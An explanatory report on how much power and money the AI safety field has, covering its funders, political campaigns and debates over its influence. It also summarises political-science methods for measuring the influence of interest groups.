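# How influential are AI safety researchers? The evidence on money, staff and results

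## What is the AI safety field, and what is disputed about its power?

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy whose members try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They worry most that people will lose control of a system more capable than humans, or that someone will use such a system to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. Observers disagree about how much power the field has. Some describe it as a handful of specialists whom people in power ignore, while others describe it as a rich network that steers companies and governments.

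Technical researchers in the field study AI systems themselves. Some work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Others work on interpretability, which means figuring out what a model is doing from its internal workings, or on evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. The field also includes people who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that apply to AI.

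### Where the researchers work

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI models and employ their own safety researchers. One is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Non-profit groups do similar work from outside these companies. For example, METR, in Berkeley, estimates how long a task AI models can finish without help. Governments have also set up institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

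Universities were slow to take up the subject. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. But most academics kept dismissing alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The field also includes advocacy groups such as ControlAI, which briefs British lawmakers on the risk of human extinction and asks them to back binding regulation.

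People move between these places, and nobody keeps a membership list. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared belonging to the community to being a progressive or a conservative, in that people belong by sharing its concerns and there is no procedure for joining. He thought a precise definition was impossible.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The term "AI safety" can refer narrowly to catastrophic risk from advanced systems or broadly to any harm from AI, including a medical classifier that fails on a blurry scan. People who argue about the field's power nearly always mean the narrow sense, but the numbers they use may be based on either.

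A literature review shows how much the two can differ. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of academic papers for work on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, then screened nearly 2,800 results down to 383. The largest of their eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that perform badly on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data. The smallest was "undesirable behaviour", and its two representative papers deal with questions central to the narrow field, namely how to make an AI agent accept correction and what happens when an agent can rewrite its own code.

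So a count based on the broad definition includes many engineers who may never have thought about extinction. This count also misses many people who focus on extinction, because the review left out the online forums where much of the narrow field publishes, as well as most papers that had not passed peer review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps. They still prefer the broad definition, partly because they think the narrow one excludes researchers who care about safety but doubt the existential scenarios. That may well be good advice for the field, but a figure for staff, papers or money means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

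### Effective altruism, LessWrong and Coefficient Giving

Three names come up in almost every argument about where the narrow field came from and who pays for it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a loosely organised movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, it took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s around charity evaluation and pledges to give to the global poor, and it now has three main causes: global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI falls under global catastrophic risk.

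LessWrong is an online forum, founded in 2009, where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. The rationalist community grew up around it and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Standard notes that he was already warning in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily in membership and ideas.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Coefficient Giving's support for AI safety research at $336 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) notes that the funder has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

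Effective altruism (EA) and AI safety are different things. Many effective altruists work on malaria or chicken welfare, and some safety researchers want nothing to do with the movement. But EA sent a lot of money and talent into early safety research, and many of the field's best-known people speak at EA conferences and share donors. As a result, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the public can hardly tell the two apart.

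### The claim that the field is powerless

*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Gabriel Alfour, February 2026) is one of the harshest accounts from inside the field. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying campaign, blames the field for the fact that most lawmakers and most of the public have never heard of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or of the argument that it could drive humanity extinct. He argues that for a decade, people worried about extinction have had more comfortable options than telling politicians about it. Investors can put money into Anthropic, engineers can join a company's safety department or a testing organisation, policy specialists can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers, and donors can fund any of these. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible on its own, but says that together they left the field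 ten years late in informing the public, while the companies got a head start.

He makes an exception for his own campaign. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them signed its statement, which calls superintelligent AI a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A commenter under Alfour's post counted only 35 signatories in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots that same month. Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they must accept the underlying worldview to pass a law that stops a great deal of money from being made. Alfour conceded that "we already have the statements, and still not the laws". Signing commits a lawmaker to little, so the 112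 signatures are better evidence that ControlAI can get meetings than that it can change the law.

Others in the field say it is losing the public argument. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to ordinary people, told Transformer that many colleagues refuse to start from what people already worry about, such as their children or a data centre next door, and that "they're not getting anywhere". Two years earlier, researchers asked 17 prominent safety experts about the community's big mistakes, and the main complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity. A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

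Even so, most Americans appear to support regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a newcomer to the field, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. It also lists places where policy had stalled or gone backwards, including Washington, London and Brussels. This suggests that the field has more trouble turning public agreement into law than winning it. The commentator Anton Leicht doubts that a mass movement would solve this. He worries that a badly run one would squander the field's credibility as a source of expertise, and that existential risk would be dropped from whatever bill finally passed.

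Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research non-profit Redwood Research, has a related complaint about AI companies. He used to think that resolving the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals would take some brilliant insight. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes him as saying that researchers now know of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or appetite to carry out.

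The columnist Parmy Olson argues that the field has few staff and little money, whereas Alfour and Shlegeris argue that it has achieved little. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote in March that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and that investment in such roles looks negligible beside the money going into more powerful systems. She calls the estimate rough. The harms she lists include ordinary errors and damage to mental health, so she does not seem to be defining safety narrowly to make the workforce look small.

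### The claim that the field is powerful

Curi's October 2026 article for Axios gives a sober version of the claim that the field is powerful. She described safety advocates as an emerging force in American elections, with $48 million spent on candidates in that cycle. She wrote that the groups behind the spending had been "well-funded for years". She also reported that researchers inside the AI companies shape policy in ways that sometimes differ from their employers' priorities.

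Curi's strongest example is Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors. A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Curi reports that an internal revolt at OpenAI was part of the reason for the withdrawal. If so, employees helped change a decision, which is stronger evidence of influence than money in a bank account.

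The $48 million depends on where one draws the field's boundary. Curi's figures include Guardrails Alliance, which she calls an AI safety group. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, puts the same group among the "AI Populists", who object more to who controls the technology than to the technology itself. Gage's own post-election figure of $44.4 million for "pro-safety" committees combines the two factions. Neither total therefore shows what the narrow field alone spent.

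Critics on the American right go further and see a network behind the calls for regulation. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, accuses Anthropic of a years-long campaign to amplify fear of AI and shape the industry's rules in its own favour, with help from a "well-funded ecosystem of think tanks, media projects, and advocacy groups". One of his examples is Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic. Moskovitz's philanthropy also helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows in major newsrooms. This link establishes a shared donor, but it doesn't show whether the people he pays act in concert.

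*The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, from the newsletter The Dossier, has the boldest wording. It credits the safety movement with "considerable power, but remarkably little resistance" and says its leaders want to be gatekeepers of AI's future. Yet the same article reports that President Trump rejected their demands for a slowdown outright and pushed for a faster pace. By then, senior figures in the administration had made effective altruism a target, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Such attacks suggest that opponents take the field seriously, but they could be overestimating or underestimating its power.

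### How both claims can be true

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Money, staff, expertise and access to decision-makers are resources. Influence is the difference a group makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. A group can have plenty of resources and little influence. Alfour thinks the field has failed, but he also says "There is a large amount of funding, talent and attention in the community", so he and Curi do not contradict each other about its resources. In 2024, Frazier judged the community well able to shape public debate, but noted that a much-publicised letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had done nothing to slow it.

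*AI's man of the moment* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that a memo went round the White House in September casting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the poster child of effective altruism. Anthropic says that he sympathises with some of the movement's tenets but does not identify as an effective altruist. Within days of the memo, Trump had invited Amodei to a private dinner. Few campaigners get that close to a president, but the invitation does not show that Amodei influenced policy.

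Olson's argument does not fit this division, since she disputes the resources too. On resources, the two sides use different standards of comparison. Safety groups may have had dependable donors for years and still be very small compared with the companies whose products they study.

People still disagree about whether Anthropic is part of the AI safety field. Wilcox treats the company's rise to a stock-market value of roughly $1.5 trillion at its flotation as the culmination of the safety campaign. Alfour sees investing in Anthropic as one way worried people avoid doing anything useful. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher who took part in the survey of 17 experts, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Counting Anthropic adds one of the world's most valuable companies to a field that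 otherwise consists mostly of non-profits, university groups, government testers and campaigners.

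## How can the power of a research field be measured?

Political scientists have tried to measure power since the 1950s, mostly by studying city governments, legislatures and lobbies. When a law passes after a group has asked for it, they cannot rerun the year without the group to see whether the law would have passed anyway. The same problem affects attempts to measure the influence of AI safety researchers.

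### What counts as power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, a definition later writers have mostly disputed. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and "commanding" drivers to keep to the right. He would have no power over them, because they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who makes the same drivers turn when they would have gone straight does have power over them. By this definition, OpenAI's employees had power over Greg Brockman if their revolt made him withdraw a political donation he would otherwise have made.

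When Dahl studied the city of New Haven, he recorded who had proposed, blocked or lost each decision, and he treated the people with the most successes as the most influential. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses the power people exercise when they keep awkward issues out of public debate. An AI company would have this kind of power if it could confine a legislature to debating labels on chatbots, so that limits on training larger models never came to a vote. The objection weakens the case for Dahl's method of counting wins more than the case for his definition of power, since someone who keeps an issue off the agenda is also getting others to do what they would not otherwise do.

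A debate that never happened is hard to study, though. *Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) complained that Bachrach and Baratz's idea was not a usable tool, because it mixes up covert control with a more general bias in the political system. For example, a legislature might never debate limits on AI training because companies lobbied quietly against them, or because no member had thought to propose them.

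Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005), went further than Bachrach and Baratz. He argued that people can also hold power by shaping what others believe and want, so that they accept their situation and have no grievances. An AI company would have this kind of power if it led people to want ever more capable systems that endangered them, so that they never asked for rules. The political scientist Nelson Polsby had earlier warned that a theorist who makes such claims can dismiss anyone who disagrees as mistaken about their own interests. Lukes accepts that researchers need to look for observable mechanisms and for ways to prove such claims wrong. The same standard applies to critics who accuse Anthropic of spreading fear of AI to shape the rules. They would have to show whose beliefs changed and what changed them, which a list of grants to journalists does not do.

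The philosopher Peter Morriss warns against equating power with resources, which he calls the vehicle fallacy, and against equating it with its exercise, which counts people as powerful only if they have visibly won something. Lukes makes the same two points and traces them to the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Lukes's example of the vehicle fallacy is the United States in Vietnam and Iraq, where it could not get its way despite its military superiority. In AI, a donor with billions may be unable to change a single company's plans, and a safety team that has never tried to stop a launch may be able to stop one.

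Keith Dowding, a political scientist who ties power closely to resources, replies that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if the resources are measured in the right way. We can probably learn more about a safety group's power by comparing its budget with its opponents' budgets than by looking at its budget alone.

In the first version of his book, Lukes said that A exercises power over B by affecting B against B's interests. He later called that a mistake, because people can be powerful while advancing the interests of others. So safety researchers' good intentions do not show that they lack power.

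A claim of powerlessness can also be self-serving because, as Morriss observes, people can escape all responsibility for an outcome by showing that they lacked the power to affect it. Gabriel Alfour blames the safety field for how little lawmakers know about extinction risk. His complaint therefore makes sense only if the field had the power to inform them and did not use it.

### How political scientists measure influence

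Andreas Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) compares the three main methods researchers use to measure the influence of lobbies. It first explains why this is difficult. Groups can lobby officials directly, campaign in public or help choose who holds office, and businesses can also sway a government simply because it needs their investment. Groups have opponents, so one that loses may still have prevented a worse outcome. And a group may have exerted its influence early, while officials were drafting a proposal out of public view.

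#### Process tracing

Researchers who use process tracing reconstruct a decision step by step, finding out what a group wanted, whom it approached, how officials responded and whether its ideas turned up in the result. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists. Cowles argued that the Round Table helped get the Single European Act of the 1980s passed, citing its access to key decision-makers, the match between its ideas and their decisions, and the timing. A researcher might do the same for AI by following a proposal from a safety team's memo, through a company's internal meetings, to the policy the company published.

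Much of this happens in private. If evidence for one link in the chain is missing, a strict researcher will conclude that the group had no influence, even when the evidence exists but is out of reach. Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to say that nobody pressured them. Some influence also leaves little evidence. Dür thinks the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react when it drafts agricultural reforms, in which case the lobbies need not do much.

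There is no agreed scale of influence either. One case study looked at a forum of oil companies that opposed a European fund to compensate victims of oil spills. The companies avoided the fund and got decisions moved to the international level, as they wanted. The researcher still judged them not particularly influential because they had affected only technical questions, but Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. The same disagreement could arise over a safety team that rewrites a company's testing procedure but does not delay any models.

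#### Attributed influence

A cheaper method is to survey the groups themselves, their rivals or outside experts. The answers should reflect every channel of influence that the respondents know about, but they measure a group's reputation for influence rather than the influence itself. When Dür and a colleague studied European trade policy, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs. In the AI debate, too, some safety advocates lament their weakness while their critics describe them as in charge. Both sides may have reasons to say so, since looking too strong invites opposition and looking too weak may lose a group its supporters.

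Broad survey questions make influence harder to measure. Dahl criticised a well-known study in which leaders in a city in the American South named the ten people they would want to decide on a major project. The researcher had not asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, so nobody could tell whether the same few people dominated every issue or different people dominated different ones. A survey about the influence of AI safety researchers would have the same flaw if it did not specify whether it meant influence on model releases, laws or public opinion.

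#### Preference attainment

Preference attainment means comparing what each group wanted with the final decision. Dür split the European Union's position in a round of world trade talks into 19 aspects and checked how often it matched the demands of business. This approach can detect secret influence, because the result should show up in the decision whatever route a group took. Researchers can also apply it to many more cases than they could trace one by one.

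The main weakness is that a match may be a coincidence. A group that wants what the public or the government already wanted will look powerful even if it did nothing. Researchers also have to know what each group really wanted, and groups may exaggerate their demands as a bargaining tactic. Finally, a simple count treats all issues alike, so a group that wins only 20% of its issues will look weak even if those are the ones it cares about most.

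One variant is especially unfair to groups with extreme aims. For every pair of participants, researchers check whose position was closer to the final decision. When two researchers applied this to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored well below the European Union and Japan. Dür suspects this is because the method penalises extreme positions. An AI safety group that wants to halt frontier development would lose nearly every such comparison, even if it had moved a law a long way towards its position.

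Dür expects process tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it, so he recommends combining them. This takes more work per case and leaves open what to do when the methods disagree. They may well do so, since Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall found in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* that the choice of success measure affects the findings. Any single percentage for the influence of AI safety researchers is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows how the researcher arrived at it.

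### How well money predicts success

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tested whether the richer side in a political fight wins more often, using 98 issues in American federal politics. They thought that earlier work had relied too much on captivating but untypical cases, so they sought a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on. They drew organisations from the lobbying reports that American law requires, giving the most active ones the greatest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue that had crossed their desk. The resulting list ranged from permanent normal trade relations with China to what Medicaid pays for clinical social work in nursing facilities.

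The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They identified 2,221 advocates and sorted them into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. About 40% of the advocates were government officials. A typical issue had two sides, one pressing for a change and the other defending existing policy. The researchers then followed each issue for about four years to see who got what they wanted.

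Baumgartner and colleagues report in their synopsis that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy despite the millions of dollars spent on them. According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. If that figure is a share of statistical variance, the correlation between resources and success is below about 0.22, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Baumgartner was blunter in an interview with Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, saying "We were all shocked" to find no correlation between the money spent and which side won.

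The researchers have two explanations. The first is that lobbyists who attract attention to an issue often attract opponents too, and the two sides' efforts cancel out. The second is that existing policy is hard to change. Whether a side is defending existing policy is one of the best single predictors of its success, better than how much money it has. Existing policy is the result of earlier fights, so groups that were rich and well connected then may already have most of what they want.

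AI safety groups that ask for new rules therefore have a harder task than companies that oppose them. The reverse is true when a safety group defends an existing law. A long run of failures is also weaker evidence that a group lacks influence than it seems. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), published by political scientists who study legislatures, policy usually stays the same but tends to change a good deal when it does move, so a group could fail for years and then have a large effect in a single year.

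Money may still matter. If the spending on two sides cancels out, a side that stopped spending might start to lose. The sample also contains only issues on which somebody was already lobbying. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that money does secure a place in Washington politics, and that in the researchers' view the issues of the poor never reach the congressional agenda. Bachrach and Baratz were worried about this absence. For a small field with an unfamiliar concern, donations may help mainly by getting the subject heard at all.

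A later European study, *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015), is also somewhat encouraging for small groups. It found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, though business could still protect its interests where groups had little conflict or where the European Parliament had a restricted role. Neither study examined influence inside companies, where many safety researchers try to have influence, so the findings apply better to AI laws than to decisions about which model to release.

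### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

Dahl turned his definition of power into a subtraction, and the same subtraction works as a definition of influence:

Influence = P(outcome if the group acts) − P(outcome if the group does not act)

P stands for probability. In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting for a tax increase if the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance if he does not. The appeal therefore raises the probability by 0.3. The highest possible result is 1, which means that a group reliably brings about something that would never have happened without it. A result of zero means that its actions make no difference.

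Suppose a hypothetical safety group takes a position on ten bills and gets its way on seven, a success rate of 70%. If six of the ten would have gone its way without its involvement, its influence is 7 − 6 = 1 bill, or 0.1 per bill. The win rate of candidates a super PAC backs needs the same correction, because some of them would have won anyway.

The group's estimated influence of one bill depends on the assumption that six of the seven bills would have passed without it, which nobody can observe. If that number is off by one, the group's influence either doubles to two bills or falls to zero. Comparing the bills that the group backed with the ones it ignored does not solve this, since a sensible group may back bills that already look likely to pass.

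The answer also depends on what "does not act" means. It could mean that the group stays out of this year's votes, or that it never existed. If the group spent the previous decade persuading lawmakers to care about AI, that work may have led to some of the six easy wins. Only the second comparison would credit the group with those wins.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out the philosopher Brian Barry's names for the parts of this sum. "Luck" is the chance of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" is how much trying increases that chance. The invented group has luck of 0.6 and decisiveness of 0.1. Barry defines power separately, as how much opposition an actor could overcome. A group that has only worked with a friendly legislature may be decisive there and still lose all its influence after an election.

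Dowding described capitalists as "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives them much of what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund think that calling this luck can excuse people too easily. They reply that such a structure is partly the product of political choices and lasts because unequal power keeps reproducing it. By Barry's definition, an AI company that benefits from a lack of regulation is lucky if it did nothing to cause it. Lukes and Haglund would ask why the law suited the company so well, and whether politicians were already afraid of driving away its investment.

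### When influence backfires

The difference between the two probabilities can be negative. Dahl imagined asking his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which inevitably makes the boy go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed home. He also noted that people said Stalin had this kind of "negative power" over the American Congress, because he influenced its votes on foreign aid in the direction he did not want.

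In the invented example, if eight of the ten bills would have gone the group's way without it, its seven wins amount to an influence of −1, even though an outsider would see a 70% success rate. Something similar could happen in AI policy if a bill lost votes because lawmakers came to associate it with effective altruism. A group whose efforts backfire still has an effect, so its critics could be right that it matters even while it fails by its own standards.

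### Whose influence is it?

Safety researchers often work for companies or depend on donors that have their own reasons for acting, so it can be hard to tell whether the researchers influenced a decision. Dahl met a similar problem when he and two colleagues tried to rank 34 American senators by influence. They had records of how the senators voted but not of what they did beforehand. A senator who guessed the majority's view and voted with it would therefore rank at the top, even if he had influenced nobody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always followed one powerful colleague, whom Dahl called a "satellite", would rank as high as that colleague.

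A safety team that approves every launch its company was going to make anyway has none of the company's power, even if the company is very powerful and the team's researchers attend its meetings.

A study can also underestimate influence. Dahl described a corporation whose president announces new policies and is obeyed immediately, although the head of the sales department suggested every one of them. A safety researcher could be in the same position if a chief executive announces her idea as his own, and a study of public statements would then miss her influence completely. Dahl's remedy was to check who took a position first and whether there was any connection through which one person could have affected the other. Timing alone would not prove the researcher's influence, because the company might have reached the same view without her.

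Donors complicate the arithmetic further. Suppose a bill passes only because a donor paid for a campaign and a skilled team ran it. The bill would have failed if either had been absent, so the formula gives each of them credit for the whole bill, and adding their scores would count the bill twice. If two groups instead each do enough to pass a bill alone, removing either changes nothing, so both score zero, even though the bill would have failed if both had been absent. We therefore can't work out the influence of the AI safety field by adding up the claims of its members. We have to imagine the whole field absent, which is a much larger change than removing one member.

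### Four tests of the field's power

Dahl did not think anyone could reduce power to a single number, even with perfect data. He could make ten students attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He saw no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power, because the people and the actions were too different to compare. A claim that AI safety researchers are powerful, or powerless, therefore has to specify over whom and over what. Four tests help to do this.

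1. Resources: how much money, staff and expertise does the field have, compared with the people it is trying to influence? Dahl called resources the "base" of power and described them as inert until someone uses them.
2. Access: can its members reach the people who make the decisions, and do so before those people have made up their minds? A meeting with a minister passes this test even if the minister ignores everything said in it.
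3. Changed decisions: did a company, government or voter do something that they would not otherwise have done? This is where the subtraction comes in, and where a researcher needs evidence about timing, rival explanations and what the decision-maker had planned.
4. Outcomes that matter to the group's aims: did the changed decision make serious harm from AI less likely? A company might adopt a new testing policy because its researchers asked for one, and then release the same models on the same dates with the same dangers.

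## How much do donors give to AI safety, and who are they?

The fullest public list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. It roughly estimates that the listed funders gave about $566 million in 2025 and will give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the 2025 money went through one organisation, Coefficient Giving. The totals exclude AI companies' and governments' own spending on safety.

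### From $9 million a year to the collapse of FTX

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the effective altruism movement, estimated that the world was spending about $9 million a year on AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put effective altruists' spending on it at about $40 million in 2019. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. These estimates are now useful only as history, and they are hard to compare because 80,000 Hours counted only effective altruists' spending and Ord's range is too wide to show whether spending rose or fell.

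Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, had promised to give away much of his fortune. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. That was about 70% of the roughly $46 million that Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in the whole of 2023.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August, and anyone who had planned on several more years of FTX money lost that too. The $32 million figure may be too high because the fund may not have paid every grant it had announced.

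The field then depended on its older donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributed the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million in 2023. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people, running events and the like), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Some of the increase from $46 million in 2023 is probably due to the wider definition used for the later figures.

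Old totals go out of date quickly at this rate. AlgorithmWatch put Coefficient's support for AI safety research at $336 million, which seems to be the total up to about the start of 2025. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund is a small funder that also runs a website where people post project proposals for anyone to support. These are its figures in millions of dollars, and it describes many of them as best guesses.

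| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit, also active in animal welfare | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
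| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science funder of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
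| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Open platform for project proposals | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Sum** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research. Its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, and the largest went to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research. Coefficient reports that most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million it has ever made came in 2026.

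Longview advises rich donors on their giving strategies and recommends grants for them to make. Astralis concentrates on Asia, including China, and on Europe, and refuses money from big AI companies and their employees. Macroscopic's AI work covers misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and getting advanced systems to cooperate with one another. Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academics, and much of its AI money goes to making AI more capable or more useful.

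Tallinn has unusually specific political aims for a research funder. According to Manifund, his priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws, certification of data centres, and off-switches. He also wants to fund good examples of AI use, such as healthcare tools. SFF recommended $63.13 million in grants in its main 2026 round, more than double the top of its forecast, partly because Moskovitz joined as a second donor.

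EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and very small projects, used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Its public database shows only $1.2 million in grants for 2025, when Coefficient's giving was doubling, and the fund closed in August 2026. BlueDot has taken over some of this work, and by November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each.

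### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient's $409 million is 72% of the listed total for 2025. Economists often describe this sort of concentration with an "effective number", which here tells us how many equally large funders would be as concentrated as the real ones:

Effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (sum of each funder's share, squared)

The effective number of funders is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of giving, so four funders with a quarter each would give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4. In 2025, Coefficient's squared share was about 0.522, Longview's was 0.011, and those of the other six funders with a figure above zero added up to 0.008. The sum is 0.541, so the effective number was about 1.8. Halving Coefficient's giving that year would have cut the listed total by 36%, compared with about 6% if SFF had given nothing.

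The same calculation for 2026 gives an effective number of funders of about 3.0, with Coefficient's share at 54%. The field therefore looks less dependent on one funder than it did a year earlier, though part of this change is based on a guess about the OpenAI Foundation.

Counting institutions can hide that one person funds several of them. Moskovitz is putting $29.03 million into SFF's 2026 round, against Tallinn's $34.10 million, and both men are also paying into Lightcone Commons. But Coefficient increasingly spends money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from these other donors. He didn't say how much of the $200 million went to AI.

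### Why these totals are soft

The totals mix published grants with plans, estimates and a few numbers that no longer appear on the funders' own websites.

Manifund got its 2025 figure for Coefficient by adding the amounts a public database lists for two funds, $324.3 million for transformative AI and $85.0 million for catastrophic risks generally. Some of the $85.0 million may have gone to things other than AI. But the database also has gaps, since Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, $351 million, is larger than the database's total for the AI fund. For 2026, the database listed only $287 million for the two funds together by the middle of October, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. Manifund found that the $160 million grant to Resolution was missing.

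By contrast, the table's expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving for 2026 is now more likely to be too low than too high. In the spring, Coefficient said it was allocating around $1 billion across AI safety and catastrophic biological risk together, and Manifund likewise describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, so the figure was then too high for AI alone. By September, however, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone, and it had committed another $150 million or more to biosecurity.

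The field won't necessarily spend $1 billion of Coefficient's money in the year Coefficient commits it, because grants can cover several years. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is one of the weakest numbers in the table. The foundation's AI resilience programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, and the last of these has little to do with losing control of an advanced system. In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of them. Without the foundation, the 2026 total is about $1.60 billion.

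Its figure of zero for 2025 is easier to check. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), the foundation's grants that year went to 208 community groups for purposes such as technology training, AI literacy and mental health support for veterans.

Several of the middle-sized funders have similar problems:

- Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Its later, vaguer statement was that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.
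- Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, so it includes animal welfare.
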